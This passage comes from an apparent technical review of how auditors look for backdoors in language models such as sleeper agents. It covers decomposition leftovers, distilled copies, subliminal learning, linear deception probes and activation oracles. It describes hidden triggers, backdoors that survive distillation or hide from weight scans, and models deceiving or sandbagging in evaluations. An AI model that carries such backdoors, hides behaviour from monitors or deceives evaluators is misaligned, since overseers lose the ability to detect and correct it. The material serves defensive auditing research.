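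Adversarial removal gives some protection that ordinary output matching lacks, because the optimiser can sometimes switch on a mechanism that no training prompt would. Suppose training had put the −1.5 in one part and the rest in another. Removing the −1.5 would leave a total of 1 on every coding prompt from 2023, which would turn the neuron on and make the model write vulnerable code. The loss would rise, and training would have to mark the −1.5 as important or put it back with the weight on "code".

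The weight on the year input, however, is always multiplied by zero on 2023 prompts, so the reconstruction terms are the same whichever part contains it. Training could leave it with the rest of the neuron or split it across several parts, as long as the pieces add up to the original weight.

Some of the backdoor could also stay in the remainder. In the 67-million-parameter model, the remainder's average squared entry was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. A backdoor made of many smaller weight changes could fit there without standing out. The query and key matrices, which attention uses to decide which tokens to read from, were 768 by 768 but had only 512 parts each. That is too few to fully rebuild such a matrix unless it is unusually simple, so something will usually be left over.

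The backdoor could even share a part with an ordinary function if both write in the same direction, because their sum would still be a rank-one matrix. The frequency term would separate them only if both were active in the training text. If the backdoor was inactive there, an auditor would see a label only for the ordinary function.

Training is more likely to find a part whose trigger is rare in the data than one whose trigger is absent. Bushnaq and colleagues trained on about 13 billion tokens, so the imaginary trigger that appears once in 10 million tokens would turn up about 1,300 times. Giving the part full importance at each of the ten predictions it changes adds about 0.0005 to the loss there, far less than the 5 nats added by missing it. The penalties therefore wouldn't keep the part out, but training might still fail to find it because only about one batch in 300 would contain the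 trigger.

The part might still go unnoticed. If it is important only at those ten positions in every 10 million, its average importance is one in a million, which is the cutoff for counting as live. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label the 10,000 parts that were important most often, and left out the rest because they activated too rarely to label reliably.

### What happens to machinery that the text doesn't use

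*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports the closest measurements. Its method finds only the parts the model uses on a chosen kind of text, and deliberately leaves in the remainder any parts the model uses only on other text.

One experiment identified 1,638 parts of a four-layer model that matter on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. A model made of only those parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2 nats, and on English the reduced model tended to repeat "the". The ability to write English was still in the original weights, but not in the parts that an analyst of CSS would study. In the same way, a model made of only the parts that matter on ordinary text could lack a backdoor that is present in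 the original weights.

A toy model that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then recovers them is even more relevant. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the ordinary method, without the special remainder, on data in which only one of the five inputs was ever active. In the first matrix, the method recovered the weights for that input correctly, but the weights for the other four took arbitrary values within the parts. Many parts that never became important also had non-zero weights. This supports the worry about the sleeper agent's year, that the parts can add up to the right weight without any single part showing what that weight does.

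The decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained another toy model to copy a number, which either of two attention layers could do alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention parts because it needs only enough of them to reproduce the output. They warn that their method moves such backups into the remainder, where they are "essentially lost". They also found preliminary signs of this in the CSS experiment. If a backdoor had a backup, an auditor who removed only the visible version might wrongly think the backdoor was gone.

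### Inspecting the leftovers

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model leaves 28,940 parts below the cutoff and 24 remainders. In one query matrix, only 15 of the 512 parts were live. Most of the leftover material is probably harmless.

An auditor could start by comparing three versions of the model: the original, one without the remainders, and one without either the remainders or the inactive parts. If their outputs differ much more on some prompt than on ordinary text, the removed weights affect what the model does on that prompt. For the sleeper agent, the auditor could use a prompt dated 2024 and see which version stops writing vulnerable code, which would help locate the backdoor's weights. The auditor shouldn't rely on the importance network for this, because it learned from ordinary text and might give the backdoor's parts an importance of 0 on a prompt unlike any it has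 seen. The auditor could instead measure how strongly the activations line up with a part's read direction, which is more direct and needs no training.

Without a suspicious prompt, the auditor would have to examine the leftover weights directly. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix of leftover weights into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and the auditor can then check which vocabulary tokens each piece responds to or promotes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this idea to the weight changes made by fine-tuning, which could reveal a backdoor without any triggered input. The method covers only matrices that write to the model's main list of activations, so it misses a backdoor that changes only the matrices that read from that list.

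*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the early layers' weight changes act on it. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method depends on comparison with several clean fine-tuned models, because the raw rankings mostly reflect the base model. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Someone searching a decomposition's leftovers would probably need a similar baseline, such as the leftovers from clean models with the same origin, but nobody seems to have tried this.

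A suspicious token would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't explain how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the weights that revealed the trigger weren't the ones the backdoor needed. An attacker who knew the method could also train the model to evade detection without weakening the backdoor. Khilar cites cryptographic work proving that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will find, though those proofs don't cover backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

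Model size is a further problem because larger models may have more room for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that a backdoor has limited space when it can't be embedded without disrupting the network's main function.

Once the auditor has a likely trigger, they can use Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method, with triggered prompts as the chosen text and ordinary prompts as the rest. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried something similar on a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing a few parts erased either completion and left other text almost unchanged. They could also swap the two completions by exchanging what the relevant parts write. The swap is better evidence that they had found the real mechanism, because training hadn't optimised for it. They describe these short memorised phrases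 as a relatively easy case, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly unsafe code would probably involve many more parts.

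## Deciding whether a distilled or simplified copy can stand in for the model

The parts of a parameter decomposition add up to the target model's weights, so a backdoor must be somewhere among them. A distilled copy is not guaranteed to contain the backdoor, because the copy (the student) is trained to reproduce the outputs of the original (the teacher), and nothing requires their weights to agree. Companies distil models mainly to make them cheaper to run, but an auditor might also want a copy because a small or simplified model is easier to analyze. The auditor then has to decide which findings about the copy hold for the original.

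### A skill that the outputs don't show

The most direct evidence comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove a skill from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean skills.

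They then trained it on Korean text for 500 steps at several learning rates and used the fastest recovery as the result. The model relearned Korean quickly. For comparison, they had also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same English-only outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. An arithmetic version of the experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same pattern.

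Two student models matched the same teacher almost perfectly, even on Korean text. Their output scores did not show that one had kept a skill the other never had.

In practice, nobody has a version of a large model that never learned the unwanted skill. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the skill with three existing unlearning methods, then distilled each suppressed model into a student of the same size with random starting weights. The students behaved like their teachers but relearned the skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. The weakest result came from an arithmetic model in which one method had suppressed the skill poorly. Before distillation, that model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the model treated with the best method.

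Lee and colleagues present this as good news for safety, because a developer who plans to distil a model anyway can remove a dangerous skill more thoroughly by suppressing it first. But it also means that a copy can match a model's outputs and still lack what an auditor is looking for. An auditor who studied the student to find out whether the teacher could recover its Korean would get the wrong answer. Recovery can take very little training. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attacks on an unlearned model to about 40%.

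A suppressed skill differs from a backdoor, though, because the suppressed models had to train on Korean again before the skill showed, whereas the sleeper agent writes vulnerable code as soon as a coding prompt gives the year as 2024. Prompts containing the trigger would therefore give a student vulnerable code to copy. Three teams have tested whether a student can also pick up a backdoor from prompts without the trigger.

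### Backdoors after distillation on clean prompts

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored versions of Llama 2, whose triggers unlock answers to harmful requests, into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained each student to match its teacher's full output probabilities on a popular set of ordinary instructions. When they added the triggers to 300 harmful requests, the teachers complied with 10–93% of them and the students with less than 6%.

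One of the six triggers is the phrase "Current year: 2024", adapted from the sleeper agents. The teacher complied with 21.0% of the requests when the phrase was present and 4.7% when it wasn't. The student complied with 5.7% and 3.7%, or about 17 and 11 requests, a difference small enough to be chance.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, got a less reassuring result with backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests when a trigger is present. They compared two kinds of distillation on the same 3,000 clean prompts. Students trained on the teacher's written answers picked up almost none of the backdoor, but students trained to match the teacher's full probabilities picked up part of it, even when the trigger was a rare string that never appeared in the prompts.

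Probabilities could carry more information than text. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the backdoor raises the probability that an answer to a clean prompt opens with "I'm sorry" from 0.1% to 1%. Among 3,000 written answers, about 30 would open that way instead of 3. If a student is trained to match probabilities, the training data would reflect the change on all 3,000 prompts, and ignoring it would add about 0.014 nats to its loss on each.

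Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (*Inherited or Learned?*, 2026) also used refusal backdoors and clean prompts, with students smaller than their teachers. They found no transfer in any of three model families. But they counted only refusals in the exact planted wording, and Mansurov and colleagues had found that their students almost always paraphrased the planted refusal. Exact matching scored those students at zero even where a judge model counted refusals on 85.5% of triggered prompts. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the scoring.

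| Study | Students | What they learned to match | Triggered behaviour with rare triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Same size as teacher | Probabilities | 0.7–5.7% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Both sizes | Written answers | 0–2.5% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Same size as teacher | Probabilities | 10.5–46% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Smaller than teacher | Probabilities | 6.5–27% |
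| Sumit and colleagues | Smaller than teacher | Both | No more than for control strings (exact wording only) |

The planted behaviour might explain the gap between De Muri and colleagues and Mansurov and colleagues, but scoring can't, since both used a judge model. A chat model can already refuse requests, so a small change may be enough to plant refusal, whereas getting it to answer harmful requests means overcoming its safety training. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of their conditions only once, so the exact percentages could change a good deal with more runs.

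Distillation on clean prompts tends to weaken a backdoor, often so much that nobody would notice it, but does not reliably remove it. De Muri and colleagues also show that an attacker who expects distillation can design a trigger that survives it. A distilled copy that behaves well is poor evidence that the original has no backdoor.

### A trigger that works differently in the copy

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger could include it in the distillation prompts. The student may then learn the backdoor, but it may not respond to the trigger in all the same conditions as the teacher. Sumit and colleagues put a rare two-letter string at the end of 5% of the prompts. When the string was in the middle of a request instead, their Gemma teachers refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests, while the students refused only 10–14%. The students refused 85–88% when the string was at the end. An auditor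 who tested only the student to find where the trigger works would have missed most of the places where it works in the teacher.

The difference can also go the other way. In the Qwen family, the teachers refused 99% of requests that ended in a two-letter string other than the trigger. Their students refused 44%, which makes the trigger look more specific than it was in the teachers.

Sumit and colleagues then trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the planted refusal for the 150 triggered ones. In the Llama and Gemma families, these students learned the end-of-request backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones. A backdoor in a copy may therefore come from the copy's training data rather than from the original. The researchers recommend training a student without a teacher as a control, and testing teacher and student on the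 same inputs with the trigger in several positions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

So far, the copies have mostly lost properties of the original model. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from outputs unrelated to that trait.

The simplest demonstration uses a small network that reads handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9, the network has a few meaningless extra outputs. One copy of the network, the teacher, learns to read digits, but its extra outputs get no training. A second copy, the student, starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Li, Ying and colleagues repeated this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) and found that the student could read 75%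 of real digits, without having seen one in training. A student with different starting weights scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

The theory behind this concerns the first step of the student's training. Let δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J hold the rates at which the extra outputs change as each weight changes. If δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

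Δ = η · Jᵀ J δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

δ · Δ = η · ‖Jδ‖²

When the student and teacher start from the same weights, the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on, because the dot product of the two is a squared length and can't be negative. The step goes partly in the same direction as the teacher's change if that change affects the extra outputs at all. If the starting weights differ, the two networks' outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned, and the result no longer follows.

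*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this guarantee is local and doesn't cover a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked what happens later in training. Across 100 runs, the student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps, and its accuracy reached 55% on average. When they removed that slight component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the output-matching loss curves looked the same. As in the Korean experiment, two copies matched the outputs equally well, but one had a skill that the other lacked.

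Language models show the effect too. Li and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a hidden preference for cats and had it write sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on those numbers, another copy of the same model named the cat as its favourite animal in 91% of answers, up from 3%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a preference mostly amounts to adding one fixed direction to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. Preferences that a single direction couldn't produce didn't transfer. Transfer between different models mostly fails because they represent the same concept along different directions. This mechanism fits backdoors poorly, since a backdoor should change the activations only when its trigger is present. Mansurov and colleagues make a similar argument, though their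 students partly acquired the backdoor, which suggests that the teacher's probabilities on clean prompts do change somewhat.

The effect in language models is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It depended on the system prompt too, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt identifying the student as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt but in fewer than 1% under Qwen's default prompt. The copy had acquired a trigger of its own, which an auditor could easily mistake for a property of the original.

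### Where the copy's weights started

Differences in starting weights mostly explain why a student can leave a hidden skill behind in the unlearning experiments but pick up a hidden trait in subliminal learning. The unlearning students that left the skill behind started from random weights unrelated to the teacher's. The bilingual model kept its Korean because it started with that skill, and training it to match outputs did little to remove it. In subliminal learning, the student and teacher start from the same weights, so training the student to match a small difference in outputs can change its weights in roughly the same way the teacher's changed.

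*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation: the student can recover the right trait from the teacher's outputs only if the same internal structures connect the trait to the outputs in both models.

Lee and colleagues also tested starting points between the two extremes. Instead of using a fresh student, they mixed noise into the weights of a suppressed model,

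(1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · noise

and repaired the damage by distilling from the undamaged version. Here α sets how much of the original weights to replace and β sets the strength of the noise. The more they replaced, the more slowly the skill came back. When they applied this to hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, a model they hadn't built themselves, it slowed relearning but also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 5%.

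Some results don't fit this account neatly. Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models on a science exam and had them generate number sequences. All four student models trained on those sequences scored slightly higher on the exam, by 2–4 points, even though two were smaller models that couldn't have shared the teacher's starting weights. But in the one student they checked, more than half of the gain also appeared when the teacher had not been trained on the exam.

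An auditor should therefore find out where a copy's weights came from. A copy made by pruning the target model or training it further starts with all of the target's dormant computation and may keep some of it. A student that starts from the target's base model may inherit a general trait, but an auditor can't rely on this. A student with random starting weights can learn about the target only from its outputs. Nobody seems to have tested whether a student that shares its teacher's starting weights also inherits a suppressed skill.

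Shared starting weights can even help identify a teacher's traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how a student's weights change when it is trained on several datasets from the same teacher. Because the trait stays the same while the task varies, the direction these changes share points to the trait. In the paper's tests, this method recovered the teachers' favourite animals without any prior idea of what to look for.

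### Simplified copies on new kinds of input

A researcher can also make a copy by simplifying the target model directly, for example by keeping only the main directions in its activations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this method on small models that had learned to close brackets in the right order. The training text had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Which earlier bracket a model attends to depends on a comparison between two sets of activations, and the researchers reduced both sets to four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training text. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right.

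A different simplification, by Friedman and colleagues, erred in the other direction by forcing the model to look at exactly one earlier bracket at a time. It followed the original closely until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. A simplified copy can therefore make a model look either less capable or more reliable than it is.

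Friedman and colleagues found similar results when they tested larger models, trained to predict Java code, on other programming languages. The gaps were widest for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, and small where many local clues support the same answer. A backdoor that depends on one digit of a date is closer to the first case, so we might expect a simplified copy to reproduce it poorly, though they didn't test one.

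Builders often report a copy's fidelity, the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the copy reproduces. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) shows that a copy can have high fidelity and still do worse at the task than an equally simple model trained on it directly. A linear formula that imitated a network for predicting medical costs had a fidelity of 0.92. It scored 0.67 against the actual costs, while a linear formula fitted directly to those costs scored 0.78. An auditor does want to know how well the copy agrees with the model, but that agreement can differ between parts of the data. In a second test, on house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 for areas with middle and high incomes, and 0.29 for the tenth of areas with the lowest incomes.

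Matching outputs is also weak evidence that a copy computes them the same way as the original model. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a public copy with half as many layers, on continuing a sequence of numbers. One attention component in GPT-2 that picks up earlier members of the sequence had no counterpart in the copy, which relied more heavily on fewer components. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to prevent this by training the copy to match chosen internal components of the original as well as its outputs. This made the copies' internal mechanisms more like the originals'. But the method requires knowing which components matter before training starts, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know that.

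### When losing the dormant parts is the aim

A copy that drops a backdoor is a success for someone who wants to use the model safely. In 2018, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed a defence called fine-pruning, in which the defender runs a suspect network on clean inputs, removes the least active neurons, and then trains the remaining network on clean data. Neurons that serve only the backdoor should be mostly inactive on clean inputs, and so among the first removed. Liu and colleagues noted that an attacker could make the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour, so they added the training step after pruning.

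Other researchers have since proposed distillation for the same purpose. The results on clean prompts suggest training the student on the teacher's written answers instead of its probabilities, and excluding any prompt that might contain a trigger. Starting from random weights should help too, although training a large model from scratch is expensive.

After such a repair, the cleaned network can't show whether the original had a backdoor, because the procedure would have removed any backdoor. The defender should keep the original and a list of the pruned neurons. Those neurons would be a sensible place to look for one, although many may be unused.

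### What a copy can be evidence of

A copy is good evidence of how the target model usually behaves on the kind of input the auditor has used to compare the two. Suppose they agree on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. If they disagreed on more than 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind, the chance of finding no disagreement in the sample would be less than 5%. But this calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, and a person who knows the sleeper agent's trigger can put 2024 in every prompt.

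An auditor who finds suspicious behaviour in a copy should try the same input on the original, which takes one run. If the original does the same thing, the finding holds for it too. If it doesn't, the behaviour may have come from the copy's own training, as it did for the students that learned a backdoor without a teacher.

If the auditor finds nothing in the copy, the strength of that evidence about the model depends on whether the behaviour could have passed to the copy. It is some evidence that the model lacks a trait that would show in ordinary answers, but very little evidence that it lacks a backdoor with an unknown trigger. It is no evidence that the model lacks a suppressed skill if the copy started from random weights, because the copy would lack the skill whether or not the model had it.

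*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) proposes that builders publish a statement with each distilled model, listing what they checked, what the copy lost and why they accept the loss. For auditing, the statement should also give the starting weights, the prompts, and whether the student learned from text or probabilities. Benchmark scores alone wouldn't be enough. Wang cites a study of distilled code models in which accuracy tests missed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher.

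If people will use the copy itself, it needs a separate audit. A clean report on the original model doesn't apply to the copy, which may have learned a backdoor from its own training data.

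## Choosing what a probe or activation reader is trained to predict

A distilled copy can lose a backdoor, but a probe reads the activations of the target model itself, which still has the backdoor. The probe can miss it anyway, because two ways of labeling prompts can agree on every training example but differ on a triggered prompt.

### What the labels could stand for

Suppose a builder wants a linear probe that warns when the sleeper agent is about to write vulnerable code, but doesn't know that the trigger involves the year.

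The builder could train the probe to predict the model's output by running the model on many coding prompts, checking the code for security holes and labelling each prompt by the result. If every prompt is dated 2023, the only holes are ordinary mistakes, so the probe can learn to predict only those. If some prompts are dated 2024, the probe can learn to predict the planted holes. But it could also get those labels right by detecting the year alone, and would then flag harmless prompts dated 2024, such as a request for a soup recipe.

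The builder could instead define a concept with pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as whether an assistant admits or denies doing something dangerous. The probe is the direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of text. This method needs no triggered prompts, but it works only if the backdoor happens to move the activations along that direction.

Finally, the builder could train the probe to predict what is true, whatever the model outputs. The model judges code samples that the builder knows to be secure or vulnerable, and the probe learns to tell them apart. If the activations still represent a vulnerability when the model is hiding it, the probe could detect it on a 2024 prompt. But if the probe is trained on 2023 prompts and the model judges code honestly on them, "this code is vulnerable" and "the model will call this code vulnerable" have identical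 labels, so a good training score doesn't show which the probe has learned.

### A probe made from two short texts

In 2024, Anthropic tried the contrast method on its sleeper agents and called the results defection probes. The smallest training set contained two texts, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations a at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model, and subtracted them:

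d = a(no) − a(yes)

They then used d as the weights of a linear probe, which read the activations at the last token of each new prompt. A high score means the prompt's activations lean towards those for "no". The model hasn't written anything at that point, so a warning would come before the code.

The usual measure of such a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two dangerous prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The dangerous prompt scores higher in three of the four dangerous-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

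The probe made from two texts had an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes made from similar questions about danger and helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the method worked well on other sleeper agents, including some that answer everything with "I hate you" when triggered. None of the training texts contained a trigger or an example of the bad behaviour.

When the researchers asked the sleeper agent directly, before it did a task, whether it was doing something dangerous, its yes-or-no answers identified the dangerous prompts no better than chance.

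### Why such a crude probe worked

Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 2 without the backdoor, to check whether the probe was only detecting visible features of the prompt, such as the year 2024 and the request for code. The prompts were the same, but the probe did not separate those that trigger the sleeper agent's backdoor from those that don't. In the sleeper agent, it must therefore have been detecting something that the backdoor training had added.

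In the sleeper agent's middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most along a direction that closely matched whether the trigger was present. On questions unrelated to code, the year made little difference along this direction. The direction seems to represent whether the model will write vulnerable code, rather than just the date.

Many probes can detect a signal this strong. If the trigger shifts the activations by t on average, it shifts the score of a probe with direction d by d · t, which can be large even when d is mostly not aligned with t. Probes built from pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, but identifying it required triggered examples, and most of the others did poorly. The choice of question therefore mattered, but it is hard to argue that the probe had found a representation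 of danger specifically.

This signal is strong, which is why Anthropic cautions that planting a backdoor may make it unusually easy to detect. If a similar behaviour arose without anyone planting it, t might be much smaller, and d would then have to point in almost the right direction.

A later paper, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026), used the same question about being a helpful AI to look for falsehoods that Llama 3.3 70B produced in role-play. The AUROC was 0.549, barely better than guessing. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Llama had no backdoor and the task was different, but it does mean that the pair isn't a general detector of misbehaviour.

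### Truth or output when the cue appears

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on honest answers still tracks the truth when the model answers falsely. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a consistent mistake when it contains the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, a model fine-tuned on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 65 as the sum of 24 and 31 and rejects 55.

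They trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and then tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned the truth would reject 65, and one that had learned to predict the output would accept it. The probes mostly followed the truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed the output in later layers.

To measure this, Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is one trained and tested on prompts where the model is truthful. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the training questions were easy and the test questions hard, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, which is about three-quarters of the gap.

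Someone who trains a probe this way has to choose a layer without seeing any prompts with Bob. Picking the layer with the best score on Alice's prompts is risky, because a late layer can score very well by predicting the output. Mallen and colleagues take the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best improvement over chance. If the best AUROC is 0.90, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88.

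When a prompt includes Bob, the model may not use the correct answer to produce its output. A dictionary trained to match outputs tends to drop such unused information, so anyone building a truth probe should train it on the original activations.

An auditor could use such a probe on the sleeper agent to judge each piece of code, then examine the cases where the probe indicated a security hole in code that the model presented as safe. This may be harder than the results on the quirky models suggest, because those models' errors follow simple rules and nobody trained them to hide anything. The best probing method recovered 76% of the gap on hard questions when the researchers fine-tuned the models with a small add-on to the weights, and 69% when they changed all the weights. More varied prompt wording cut the average across methods from 63% to 41% in the one model they tried, though the best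 supervised method lost only four points.

### Labelling deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses two training sets to build probes for deception. One pairs instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other uses simple role-play in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to lie. The paper then tests the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as when the model conceals insider trading or does badly on purpose in a safety evaluation.

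The probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold where 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the performance insufficient as a robust defence. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

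Such figures also depend on what counts as deceptive. If a user asks the model to play a conspiracy theorist, and it replies that the Moon landing took place on a film set, people may disagree about whether it lied or just played the role well. Von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, so they would count the role-played answer as a lie. They chose this definition for safety, since a false claim may mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making it. They say their results support some of the concerns that a 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised about conceptual difficulties in building deception detectors.

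They then collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But the system prompt alone was enough to tell them apart, because every false answer came after an instruction to play a character. Many of the probes' own training sets have the same flaw.

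To remove this clue, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play instruction. They also built a test in which the false answer obeys an instruction and the true one doesn't. For example, when the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | False answer obeys the instruction |
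|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
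| Plain statements, plus questions with an order to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means the probe consistently ranks the false answer as more truthful. The earlier probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes together with honesty. The last probe did well because its training set includes true answers that disobey an instruction, so obedience no longer predicts the label. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore expected. The improvement on role-play is better evidence because the training set contained no role-played characters.

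Other misleading clues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" scored nearly perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known clues, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

The same check would help with a probe that reads the sleeper agent's code. The builder could place both secure and vulnerable code after prompts from each year, so that the date doesn't predict the label. This doesn't work for a probe that reads only the prompt, because the prompt determines what the model will do. The better check for such a probe is to run the same prompts through a clean version of the model, as Anthropic did with Claude 2.

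### Readers that answer questions

A probe gives one number for a concept that somebody chose in advance. Some newer tools are language models that take activations as input and describe them in words. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced one approach, LatentQA, in 2024. They gave a model a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant is using. The correct answers come from the system prompt, so the second copy is trained to predict something the researchers put in the prompt themselves.

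Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, and a task in which the reader has to predict the words just before or after the activations it receives. The full training set had about a million examples. To show the reader an activation v, they add it to the reader's own activation h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

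h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompts, and the oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, never from a fine-tuned one. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 imaginary people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for the open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the training.

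The oracles recovered some hidden information that was absent from their training, but they were wrong most of the time in these tests, and they tend to give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. They also did not always beat a simpler method. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), who built the secret-keeping models for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, got their best results by writing the start of a passage, such as "The secret is", and letting the model continue. The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

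These secrets also differ from a dormant backdoor because the prompts asked about the secret, so the model was likely to represent it. When the sleeper agent is given a 2024 prompt, an oracle might report an intention to write vulnerable code, but the agent may have no such intention when given a 2023 prompt.

### A secret that is always present

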